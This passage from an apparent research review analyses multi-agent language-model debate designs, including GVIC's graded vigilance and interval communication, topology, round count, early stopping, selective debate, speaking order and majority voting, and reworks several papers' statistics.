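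The correct condition is that N and g have no common factor larger than 1. Answers travel around the ring in steps of g, so they can't reach every agent otherwise. Instead, the agents split into separate groups, and the number of groups equals the largest common factor of N and g. Five agents with a spacing of 2 meet the condition, so the problem doesn't affect the reported results. Six agents don't meet it, and neither does any larger group that m divides evenly. With m = 3, nine agents form three closed groups of three, and twelve form four. Ten agents with m = 3 have a spacing of 4 and split into two groups of five.

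Another problem arises with four agents and m = 3. The spacing is 2, so each agent's second source is four places ahead, which is the agent itself. Each agent then reads only one other answer, and the group splits into two pairs.

These faults are easy to fix. A prime number of agents never splits into separate groups, and a designer could also pick a different spacing or change it between rounds. But anyone who copied the six-agent illustration would unknowingly build two separate debates instead of one.

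### The ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system to see what each contributes. Zou and colleagues ran one with GPT-3.5 on the harmful requests of SAFE-RLHF, testing all three communication patterns with and without graded vigilance. The agents without it were told to be useful while keeping their answers harmless. As in the main experiment, GPT-4 compared each system's answers with a single agent's on 100 questions. The table gives the results in per cent.

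| Agents | Pattern | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded | Full | 27 | 64 | 9 | 18 |
| Ungraded | Neighbour | 33 | 60 | 7 | 26 |
| Ungraded | Interval | 33 | 61 | 6 | 27 |
| Graded | Full | 35 | 51 | 14 | 21 |
| Graded | Neighbour | 42 | 46 | 12 | 30 |
| Graded | Interval | 52 | 41 | 7 | 45 |

With ungraded agents, interval and neighbour communication scored almost the same, and both did better than full connection. With graded agents, interval communication scored 15 points higher than neighbour communication. Graded vigilance added only 3 points under full connection and 4 under neighbour communication, but 18 under interval communication. On these figures, GVIC's graded vigilance helps little unless the agents also use interval communication.

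Interval communication had no big lead among ungraded agents, which is roughly what one should expect if the idea works. When all the agents have the same model and the same prompt, agent 3 is no more like agent 2 than it is like agent 5, so an agent gains nothing by reading someone two places away instead of next door. Feng and colleagues prove a related result. If the agents are interchangeable and a vote decides the answer, changing which agent takes which position in the pattern doesn't change the expected accuracy. Once the prompts differ, the agents' numbers carry information, because a larger distance usually means a larger difference in caution.

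The 15-point lead is much less certain than the table makes it look, though. Score each question as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. With W and L as the shares of wins and losses, the variance of the score is

W + L − (W − L)²

This variance is 0.39 for graded agents under the interval rule and 0.45 for graded agents in the neighbour ring. If the 100 judgements for each system are independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.39 + 0.45)/100), or about 9 points. The lead is about 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% range of roughly −3 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

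The claim that spacing helps more when the agents differ is weaker still. It depends on the difference between a 15-point lead with graded agents and a 1-point lead with ungraded ones, and that 14-point difference has a standard error of about 12. With graded agents, interval communication's 24-point lead over full connection is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation for it. These calculations may overstate the uncertainty if all the systems answered the same questions, because comparing them question by question could be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. GVIC's final design was also the best of six combinations, and choosing the best result tends to exaggerate its lead.

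Full connection came last even though it has the same mean gap in vigilance as interval communication (2.0), so contrast in vigilance does not seem to be all that matters. It is more plausible that agents do better when they read fewer answers and better again when those answers differ, which would explain the order of the three patterns. But the size of the effect is also puzzling, because a rise in the net win rate from 30% to 45% seems large for replacing one source per agent and raising the mean gap by less than half a level.

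Zou and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the losses. Graded vigilance raised the losses from 9 to 14 under full connection and from 7 to 12 in the neighbour ring, but only from 6 to 7 under the interval rule. They suggest that the low-vigilance agents wrote harmful replies, and that interval communication let the high-vigilance agents correct them. But this correction was available in all three patterns. Under full connection, every low-vigilance agent reads every high-vigilance one, and in a closed neighbour ring, agent 1 already reads agent 5, the most cautious. The interval rule has agent 1 read the neutral agent 3 instead of agent 2, and agent 2 read the cautious agent 4 instead of agent 3, which might help a little. The explanation works better if the neighbour pattern was an open row, where agent 1 would have read only agent 2. The difference between 12 and 7 losses is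 also only five questions out of 100, which could easily be chance.

The ablation also doesn't test the three patterns on the Helpful dataset, even though graded vigilance makes it harder to answer ordinary questions well. A pattern that spreads caution more effectively should do well on SAFE-RLHF's harmful requests, but it might also spread needless warnings when a question is harmless. Without the Helpful test, the ablation doesn't show whether spacing improves the balance between safety and helpfulness or only makes the group more careful.

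### How much does the pattern matter elsewhere?

Newer studies of reasoning problems mostly find small differences between fixed patterns when the agents are copies of one model. Wang and colleagues ran debates with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, each reading two others. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 76.3% when agents read their neighbours in a ring, and 77.1% when each read one fixed neighbour and one distant agent that changed every round. The second pattern resembles GVIC's five-agent pattern, which also pairs a near source with a farther one. A pattern learned from practice questions did no better than the ring, and all seven ways of choosing sources that they ran at full length, including random choice, scored between 75.7% and 77.1%.

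Full connection isn't always worse than a ring. Feng and colleagues tested five agents with six models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, on four benchmarks of knowledge, factual accuracy and mathematics. Averaging the 24 accuracies in their main table gives 69.0% for full connection and 67.9% for a ring. The averages in their text are lower, at 62.0% and 60.9%, but the gap is about the same. The ring did better on the hardest mathematics and worse on professional knowledge. So the advantage of sparse connection that Li and colleagues saw doesn't seem to be general, although its lower cost is.

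Dhayalkar (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. He placed 12 copies of a small open model in a network, gave them different starting beliefs about a statement, and let them exchange levels of confidence for eight rounds. He repeated this with eight models and four connection patterns, including full connection and a ring. For false statements, such as popular myths, changing the pattern moved a group's final confidence by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of larger groups, switching between neutral, assertive, hedged and long-winded messages shifted the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. If that carries over to GVIC, how agent 5 phrases its warning could matter more than which agents read it.

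But the title is broader than the experiment. The agents exchanged a number and a short message, and each read one other agent's view at a time, even in the fully connected network. This removed one of the main differences between full and sparse debate, the amount each agent has to read. The copies also shared one prompt, so the experiment had nothing like graded vigilance.

The pattern of connections can matter more in other settings. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied a game in which agents try to settle on a shared name for something, with between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents whose behaviour came from four language models. The pattern affected how quickly the agents agreed and sometimes whether they agreed at all, but it rarely changed which name won. It had a larger effect on how easily a determined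 minority could overturn an established name. A minority in the best-connected positions needed only a sixth as many members as one scattered at random. GVIC's rule has an advantage here that the GVIC paper doesn't mention. Except in groups so small that an agent ends up reading itself, every agent has exactly m − 1 readers, so no level of vigilance gets a larger audience than the others.

Sparse connection may still give a single bad answer more influence. When five agents are fully connected, each agent reads four answers from others, so a bad answer is one of four. Under the interval rule, it is one of two for the agents that read it. This matters for GVIC because some of its agents start from a false assumption on almost every question. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such an answer spreads by replacing some agents' responses with biased ones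 and counting how many later decisions changed. The agents had to predict a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a patient would return to hospital. Decisions changed least in fully connected and mesh networks and most in chains and cycles. However, the agents in the chains and cycles answered in sequence, which may account for part of the difference, so it is unclear whether a ring in which everyone answers at once is similarly fragile.

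The best support for the idea behind interval communication comes from methods that choose the links during the debate. In the PEAR system of Feng and colleagues, each agent answers and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. Before each round, a program favours links from a confident agent to an unsure agent with a different answer. It also avoids unsure sources and giving more readers to agents that have already persuaded many others. About 68% of its links joined agents who disagreed, compared with 43% to 50% in the other patterns. Its accuracy in the main table averages 74.8%, almost six points above full connection. On three of the smaller models, the complete method scored 65.7%, and 60.4% without the rule that favours disagreement. Dropping either of the other two rules lowered accuracy at least as much, so disagreement explains only part of the gain.

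This method also improves debates among copies of one model. That is consistent with the argument that positions don't matter when agents are identical, because identical agents can still give different answers to the same question, and a program that reads those answers can use the differences in a way that a fixed spacing can't. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports something similar for a system in which trained controllers decide who debates whom. The system beat ordinary debate even when all the agents had the same model and prompt, and it did better still when the agents were more diverse.

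GVIC instead uses the prompts to predict who will disagree. This prediction is probably most accurate in the first exchange and gets worse as the agents revise their answers. By the last round, agents 1 and 5 may have nearly the same answer, and the spacing between them would achieve nothing. Choosing links by actual disagreement would avoid this, but it is harder for questions about values. PEAR only has to check whether two agents chose the same option or reached the same number. With free-text replies, a program would have to tell whether two answers differ in how much they help or warn the person asking, not just in wording.

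## Does it help if models exchange messages less often?

The interval in GVIC is a distance between agents, and every agent still reads others in every round. Designers can also have agents communicate less often by running fewer rounds, stopping once the answers settle, debating only when a single model's answer looks doubtful, or having agents work alone between exchanges. Researchers have tried the first three on language models, and all of them save a lot of computation with little or no loss of accuracy, at least on questions with checkable answers. The best evidence on working alone between exchanges comes from people and from simulations.

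### Three rounds instead of fourteen

Wang and colleagues varied both the length and the communication pattern of debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini. A full debate had 14 rounds. The agents answered alone in the first round and revised their answers in parallel in the rest. The most common final answer became the group's answer. The questions came from five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA (school science), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

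Besides the fixed ring, the experiments included a version in which a program randomly drew two new sources for each agent before every round. At full length, this random version scored 76.87% and the ring 76.27%, both at about 57,000 tokens per question. When the random version stopped at round 3, after two exchanges, it scored 77.33% at about 12,400 tokens per question. The other eleven rounds used about 45,000 tokens per question and didn't raise the average.

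Wang and colleagues also scored the answers after each round of the long debates. Average accuracy was close to its peak from round 2 to round 5, and the differences between round 3 and the neighboring rounds were small enough to be due to chance. Three rounds therefore has no clear advantage, and even one exchange seems to provide most of the benefit of these debates.

They then repeated the comparison on three of the benchmarks with newer models. In each cell below, the first number is for 14 rounds and the second for 3, both with random sources. Accuracy is in per cent, and the token counts are averages over the three benchmarks.

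| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.33 / 92.67 | 90.00 / 90.00 | 42.00 / 48.67 | 62,900 / 13,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.67 / 94.00 | 94.00 / 94.67 | 66.00 / 66.67 | 62,300 / 14,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.33 / 94.67 | 96.00 / 91.33 | 62.67 / 60.67 | 40,600 / 11,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.67 / 88.00 | 98.67 / 99.33 | 54.67 / 58.67 | 33,500 / 7,700 |

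Three of the four models had a higher average after 3 rounds than after 14. The exception was GPT-4.1, which fell from 96.00% to 91.33% on GSM8K when the debate stopped early. Its agents may still have been catching arithmetic errors in the later rounds.

But that loss and the gains elsewhere are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini on GPQA-Diamond twice with the same three-round procedure, once in separate short debates and once by cutting off longer ones. It scored 43.33% in the short debates and 48.67% in the cut-off ones, a bigger difference than GPT-4.1's loss. The samples also look small. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of two thirds of a point, which is what three runs of 50 questions would produce, although the paper reports five runs. If there were only 50 questions, each one was worth two points in a run. The saving in tokens is certain, though, because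 it follows directly from running fewer rounds.

Every question in the study has one correct answer, and none of the benchmarks tests values, helpfulness or harmlessness. The results therefore can't show how many rounds agents need to combine a warning with useful advice.

### Why the best length may depend on the task

More discussion should help most when the agents know different things. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built such tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents must choose North Hill, East Town or West City as a refuge. They all know facts that make North Hill look like the worst choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town,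 and a fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts make North Hill the right answer, but nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. A single agent with all the facts was right 73.3% of the time. Li, Naito and Shirado suggest that the longest discussions reinforced a wrong consensus. That is plausible, but if the margins they report are standard errors, the drop from 15 to 20 rounds is only about 1.3 standard errors. It is much clearer that discussions of every length tested fell far short of the single agent's accuracy.

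What the agents had to write in each round mattered far more than the number of rounds. In a structured version, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. On a set of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, and those of two Gemini models from 17.3% and 4.3% to more than 72%. The structured discussion was short, but it also changed what the agents talked about, so the improvement can't be attributed to brevity. In an ordinary debate, where every agent gets the same question and no private facts, agents have less new information to share in extra rounds.

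The best number of rounds also varied by task in *DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system in which agents with different jobs, such as developer and tester, work under a manager model. The system is closer to a team than to a debate, but its agents also revise over several rounds. In tests with fixed numbers of rounds, accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programs, peaked at 92.07% with 5 rounds and then slipped. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising until round 9, when it reached 87.14%. Lu and colleagues think that once a program works, further messages lead to needless edits, whereas long derivations benefit from more checking. The mathematics set seems to have had only 70 problems, so each is worth 1.4 points and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

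### Stopping when the answers settle

If the right length varies, a program could watch the answers and end the debate when they stop changing. Wang and colleagues tried this with a score for how unsettled the group is:

U = H / (2 log n) + c / (2n)

Here n is the number of agents and c is the number that have changed their answer since the last round. H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are. It is zero when all the agents agree and log n when they all differ, so U runs from 0 to 1. If six of eight agents give one answer, two give another, and one of the eight has just changed its answer, U is about 0.20. The debate stops once the leading answer has stayed the same and U has stayed below one third for two transitions in a row.

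This rule scored 77.20% with about 18,600 tokens per question, so it was no more accurate than always stopping at round 3 and used about 50% more tokens. The rule can never stop before round 3, because two settled transitions take three rounds. It stopped soon after that on the easy benchmarks and ran much longer on the hard ones. On GPQA-Diamond it used about 38,300 tokens, twice as many as the fixed cutoff, and scored 44.00%, compared with 43.33% for the fixed cutoff. The extra rounds went to the questions on which agents disagreed, but they hardly improved the answers. A simpler rule that checked only whether the leading answer had stayed the same used 13,800 tokens and scored 76.13%.

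Neither rule can detect an error that all the agents share from the beginning, and such a debate ends at the first opportunity.

In DyTopo, by Lu and colleagues, a manager model determines when the work is finished. With the base model MiMo-V2-Flash, this approach scored 92.07% on HumanEval and 87.14% on the mathematics problems, exactly matching the best fixed number of rounds for each. It did not beat those scores, but it is useful when nobody knows the best number of rounds in advance.

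*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies early stopping to panels of model judges. It models how often the judges are collectively right with a mixture of Beta-Binomial distributions, a standard way to describe counts of successes when the chance of success varies. The debate ends when this mixture changes little, as measured by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They report more accurate judgements than majority voting without losing efficiency.

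### Debating only when an answer looks doubtful

Skipping the debate on most questions uses even less computation. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), a single agent first answers the question and gives its reasoning. It must then argue for a plausible alternative, choose between the two, and state its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability, and a small neural network computes a score from these features and the stated confidence. If the score is below 0.7, three agents with different personas debate the question. Otherwise, the first answer stands.

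To see how much such a filter could help, Fan and colleagues ran both the single agent and the debate on every question, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Debate corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong. These are the results for their three text benchmarks, in per cent. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects.

| Benchmark | Debate corrects | Debate spoils | Single agent | Always debate | Selective debate |
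|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 11.9 | 6.6 | 76.6 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 4.2 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 14.0 | 71.3 | 76.4 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, constant debate raised accuracy by only five points because it spoiled nearly three correct answers for every four wrong ones it fixed. The selective system debated about 22% of the questions. These included most of the cases that debate would fix (16.2 of the 19.1 points) and few of those it would spoil (2.7 of the 14.0), so the selective system's final accuracy was much higher.

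This large gain appeared only on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, including three with questions about pictures, selective debate scored within 1.4 points of constant debate. The single agent's 71.3% also looks low for grade-school arithmetic, possibly because Fan and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens. A different limit might have left less room for improvement. The token savings were more consistent. On MedQA, for example, selective debate used 1,300 tokens per question, compared with 4,034 for constant debate.

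The filter did worst on MMLU, where it skipped about half of the debates that would have corrected an error. Fan and colleagues explain that a wrong answer to a short factual question often sounds fluent and confident, so the text gives little sign of the error. They also found that the model's stated confidence was a poor guide by itself, because it was often high for wrong answers.

A filter like this has to learn from examples, and Fan and colleagues trained theirs on answers marked right or wrong. Training one to predict whether a reply to the crocodile enthusiast needs a debate would require replies that people had marked as too harmful or too cautious, and none of the six benchmarks has such labels.

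### Speaking at once or in turn

Even with a fixed number of rounds, agents can answer in parallel, as in synchronous debate, or take turns, as in round-robin debate, where each agent sees what earlier speakers wrote in the same round. Taking turns spreads information faster, but only the first speaker forms a view without hearing the others.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, compared games of Mafia in which players made statements simultaneously, made them sequentially, or made none. In this party game, a few players are secretly mafia and know one another, while the rest are citizens who know only their own role. Each day, in games with statements, every player makes one, and then all players vote at the same time on whom to eliminate. Each night the mafia eliminate a citizen. The analysis covers 7,416 games with 8 to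 100 players, all copies of Claude Haiku 4.5.

Huang and Xiao compared simultaneous statements, turn-taking and silence across nine combinations of group size and number of mafia. Votes were better at finding mafia with simultaneous statements than with silence in all nine. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the citizens won 70% of games when statements were simultaneous and 29% when everyone was silent. Turn-taking did clearly worse than simultaneous statements in seven combinations and clearly better than silence in only three.

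The players' first games show how taking turns can destroy information. When everyone wrote at once, 91% of citizens claimed to be citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did. A missing claim was a clue, and the first vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about 4 expected by chance. When players spoke in turn, the mafia could copy earlier claims. Only 2% of them claimed to be citizens if nobody had done so before them, but 39% did after three earlier claims. The first vote hit a mafia member in only 1 of 23 of these games.

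Under turn-taking, players also eliminated the day's first speaker 1.66 times as often as chance would predict. That speaker was usually a citizen, and 49% of later statements named them. Groups agreed about equally often under both rules, with at least three quarters of the votes going to one player on about 13% to 14% of days. But that player was mafia 2.53 times as often as chance would predict when statements were simultaneous, and only 1.08 times as often when players took turns. Huang and Xiao connect this to evidence from human groups that seeing other people's judgements can make a crowd less accurate.

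The experiments used almost only one model, though, in a game where some players have a reason to lie. Agents debating an arithmetic problem have no such reason, so turn-taking may do less damage there. Also, once players could pass strategy notes to later games, the citizens stopped announcing their role, so a missing announcement quickly became less useful as a clue.

Order can matter even when all the agents answer at once, because the program still pastes their answers into the next prompt one after another. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed only this order, in debates with ten agents and one exchange. On a test of logical deduction, putting the correct answers last raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 41.2% to 64.0%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 87.2% to 90.4%.

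Nobody can use that arrangement in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore suggest putting the answer with the most support last. This added 2.0 points for GPT-4o-mini on logical deduction, 1.2 on a test about geometric shapes and nothing on mathematics. But later answers had more influence whether or not they were correct, so this order gives the majority a further advantage, which helps only when the majority is right. In a separate test on three questions, 20 opposing answers placed after 40 others were enough to change the result by 50%.

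A study that compares communication patterns should therefore shuffle the order of the pasted answers. Otherwise, a pattern might seem better only because it puts better answers last. These experiments all concern reasoning or games, so the effect of speaking order in moral debates needs to be tested separately.

### Working alone between exchanges

The simultaneous statements in Mafia helped because each player wrote theirs before hearing the others. Pauses between exchanges might similarly help by giving agents time to search independently before their opinions converge.

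Suppose each of three agents has a 30% chance of finding a good solution. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If two of them see the first agent's attempt before they start and only polish it, the group's chance stays near 30%. But agents that never communicate can't share a good solution once one of them has it. Alternating between separate work and exchange could give a group the benefits of both, if the others recognise the good solution.

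Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested this with people in their 2018 paper *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*. Groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Members of some groups saw one another's routes in every round, while members of other groups saw them intermittently or never. Groups without contact found the best possible route more often than groups with constant contact, but their average route was worse. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as those without contact, and their average was about as good as with constant contact. Routes improved most when people saw one another's work again after a period without contact.

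In the same experiment, when people could reload their own best earlier route and modify it, their average results improved but they explored less, much as they did under constant contact. This may matter for language models because debate programs usually give each agent its own last answer to revise. A private round run this way might produce only small edits, so a designer who wants a fresh search may have to leave the old answer out of the prompt.

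Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* makes a related argument for having fewer connections. In his simulations, scientists try to find out which of two methods works better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, observes how often it succeeds, and updates their beliefs based on their own results and their neighbours'. The better method may happen to do poorly in early trials. If everyone hears about every result, the whole community may then abandon it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two others, those early results spread more slowly, so someone is more likely to keep testing the better method. The sparsely connected communities settled on the right method more often, but they took longer.

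This advantage may be limited to hard problems. In a 2017 paper, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor explored the model further and found that sparse connection helped only in a small range of cases, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods that were almost equally good. When learning was easier, more communication did no harm and helped the community reach its answer sooner.

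Working apart also wastes effort when one agent's findings would save others work. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts search tasks by how much work such findings save. A wrong password guess rules out only that password, so sharing it just saves other agents from repeating it. But if an agent looking for a fault in a system's configuration rules out one setting, it also rules out every hypothesis that includes that setting. Agents that don't hear about this may keep testing those hypotheses.

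A pause between messages does nothing by itself, because a language model doesn't think between prompts. A pause could help only if each agent used it to write new answers without reading the others' answers. Debates already begin with a round of independent answers, so more private rounds would help only if they produced something the first one missed. Zollman's scientists collect new data whenever they work, but an agent that rewrites its answer alone just gets another sample from the same model, unless it also has a new prompt or a tool to consult.

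In a control that comes fairly close to testing this, Huang and Xiao replaced the public statement in Mafia with a private turn for analysis. This didn't improve results for either of the two groups they tried. However, those players never exchanged statements, so the control doesn't test a mix of private work and exchange.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested timed pauses in communication between language models on moral or safety questions, and the findings about routes, arithmetic and Mafia can't replace such a test. People comparing two routes can see which is shorter, so a good solution found in isolation spreads easily once contact resumes. Agents comparing two replies to the crocodile enthusiast have no such measure, and they might drop the better reply as readily as adopt it. A direct test would be fairly simple. Every group would write the same number of answers,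 but agents would read one another's answers every round in some groups, every third round in others, and only once, at the end, in the rest. People would then count the harmful replies and the needless refusals separately.

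## Does debate add anything to a vote over independent answers?

Five agents can each answer a question without communicating, and a program can take the most frequent answer. This takes much less computation than a debate because no agent has to read the others' answers or revise its own. Studies that compare a debate only with a single agent can't separate the benefit of having several answers from any benefit of letting the agents exchange them.

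In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effect of voting separately from that of debate. They gave seven benchmarks to five agents, all copies of the same small open model, and took a majority vote before the agents saw each other's answers. The agents also debated for two, three or five rounds and then voted. In some debates every agent read every other agent's answer, in others the agents formed a ring, and in the rest a central agent read all the answers and wrote the new one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using whichever number of rounds worked best.

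| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Vote before any exchange | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Debate, full connection | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| Debate, ring | 73.30 | 69.90 |
| Debate, central agent | 66.72 | 60.94 |

Full and ring debates beat a single agent, but the vote beat every kind of debate. For Qwen, the gap came entirely from one benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of full debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, those two methods averaged 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points without the arithmetic benchmark. So debate didn't reliably add anything to a vote, though these results don't show that it always loses. Three copies of GPT-4 gave similar results on four benchmarks, where the vote and the best debate were never more than about a point apart.

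The way a program extracts the final answer from each reply can change whether debate or the vote scores higher. On GSM8K, with the extraction rules of Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with the vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with a labelled answer in curly brackets, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. They suspect that some earlier reports of gains from debate reflect correct answers that the program missed. Their own setup may have similar problems, since a single copy of the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 7B model's 87.1%.

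Debate has shown small gains over a vote elsewhere. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.04% accuracy on GPQA for its debate system and 52.53% for a vote among independent agents. Those scores are consistent with a set of 198 questions, where the difference would be three answers.

### What a vote does

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five agents independently has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

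10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

The vote is therefore more accurate than any single voter, and with 25 agents it would be right about 85% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote among five is right about 32% of the time, so voting makes a group that is usually wrong less accurate. If each agent is right 50% of the time, voting doesn't change the accuracy.

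With more options, the right answer only has to be the most popular. If each agent picks it 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote of five is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let N be the number of agents, K the number of options, and Δ the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. As long as N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

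1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

This approaches 1 as the group grows, but it is of little use for small groups. In the first example, Δ is 0.2, so the formula applies only to groups of more than 50.

These probabilities are for one question, but a benchmark contains many questions of varying difficulty. Voting raised Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, presumably because the copies got different problems wrong or made different mistakes. On professional medicine it raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%, probably because the copies tended to make the same errors. Voting also can't help when the copies all tend to refuse the same harmless request.

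### Why an exchange may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model of debate. An agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which the counts define, and then draws an answer from those probabilities. Its overall chance of giving an answer is still that answer's share of the counts.)

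In each exchange, the agent reads several answers, including its own last one, and adds one count for each. Suppose it starts with S counts, of which a are for the right answer. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its belief in the right answer becomes

(a + c) / (S + n)

Suppose five agents all start with counts of 3 and 2 and all read one another's answers. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. In a single debate, every agent's belief rises to 0.7 if four answers are right and falls to 0.5 if only two are. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, the gains and losses cancel exactly.

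The same holds for any starting counts. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, so that a = pS. If the answers it reads are also right with average probability p, then c is np on average, and the expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It may rise or fall a great deal, but playing more rounds doesn't raise the expected amount.

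This result is about one agent's belief, but a debate ends with a group vote. In the example, the exchange doesn't improve the vote either. A vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one exchange. The agents have all moved in the same direction after reading the same answers, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

The model leaves out reasons, which are the main thing debate is supposed to add. An agent adds one count for an answer whether the argument behind it is excellent or terrible. The theorem therefore shows only that exchanging answers has no expected benefit unless something gives the right answers extra influence. Arguments could provide that influence, but whether language models weigh them well enough is an empirical question.

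To test the model, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and called the results essentially flat. Most of Qwen's results were flat, including its accuracy on professional medicine, which stayed at 80%. But its accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The record also starts at round 1, whereas the paper numbers the independent answers as round 0. Agents working alone answered 81.4% of the arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 54.0% for the debating agents at round 1. If round 1 comes after the first exchange, that exchange lowered accuracy substantially, although formatting errors could explain some of the drop.

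A more direct check supports the theory better. On formal logic, with the agents connected in a ring, the researchers ran each subsequent round five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy never moved by more than 2.3 points.

### Does graded vigilance escape the result?

The theorem assumes that the answers an agent reads, including its own, are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself. This always holds for identical agents under full connection. It can fail in a ring, even with identical agents, because they soon read different answers. In a ring of four where only agent 1 starts with the right answer, agents 2 and 4 read that answer and agent 3 doesn't, so agent 3 becomes less accurate than its neighbours.

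Graded vigilance violates the condition from the start, because some agents are more likely than others to answer correctly. If someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, the most cautious agent is more likely than the least cautious one to correctly refuse. But this doesn't guarantee that the group improves. Suppose five agents have chances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 of handling the request correctly, and each belief rests on five counts. Under full connection, each agent reads three right answers on average. The worst agent's expected belief rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the best agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the group's average stays at 0.6.

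Choi and colleagues prove that the collective belief of a mixed group of agents is a martingale if the agents are fully connected and have the same total count. This means that the group's expected belief after the next round equals its current belief, even though the same isn't true of each agent. The same arithmetic applies to GVIC's interval rule with five agents, because the same number of agents read each answer. In this model, agents with different levels of caution move closer together, but the group doesn't become more accurate on average.

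The average can change if some agents hold their beliefs more firmly, which the model represents with more counts. A firm agent moves less and pulls the others towards it. This would help GVIC if the firm agents had the right assumption about the question. But if the high-vigilance prompt makes an agent harder to persuade, the group will drift towards caution on every question, including harmless ones such as how to kill a frozen process on a laptop.

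The closest experiment used personas instead of vigilance. Choi and colleagues told Qwen agents to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer. Without personas, the vote scored 79.4%. With them, it scored 82.4% before any exchange, and the best debate scored 84.2%. Much of the gain from the different prompts appeared before the agents read each other's answers, and the debate's extra 1.8 points amount to five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, with a different set of personas, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate scored 89.0%.

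The model also assumes a fixed list of possible answers, so its agents cannot write a new reply that combines a warning with useful advice. Choi and colleagues suggest extending it to free text by counting clusters of replies with similar meanings. That would still treat debate as a choice among existing positions, whereas GVIC is meant to produce replies that no agent would have written alone.

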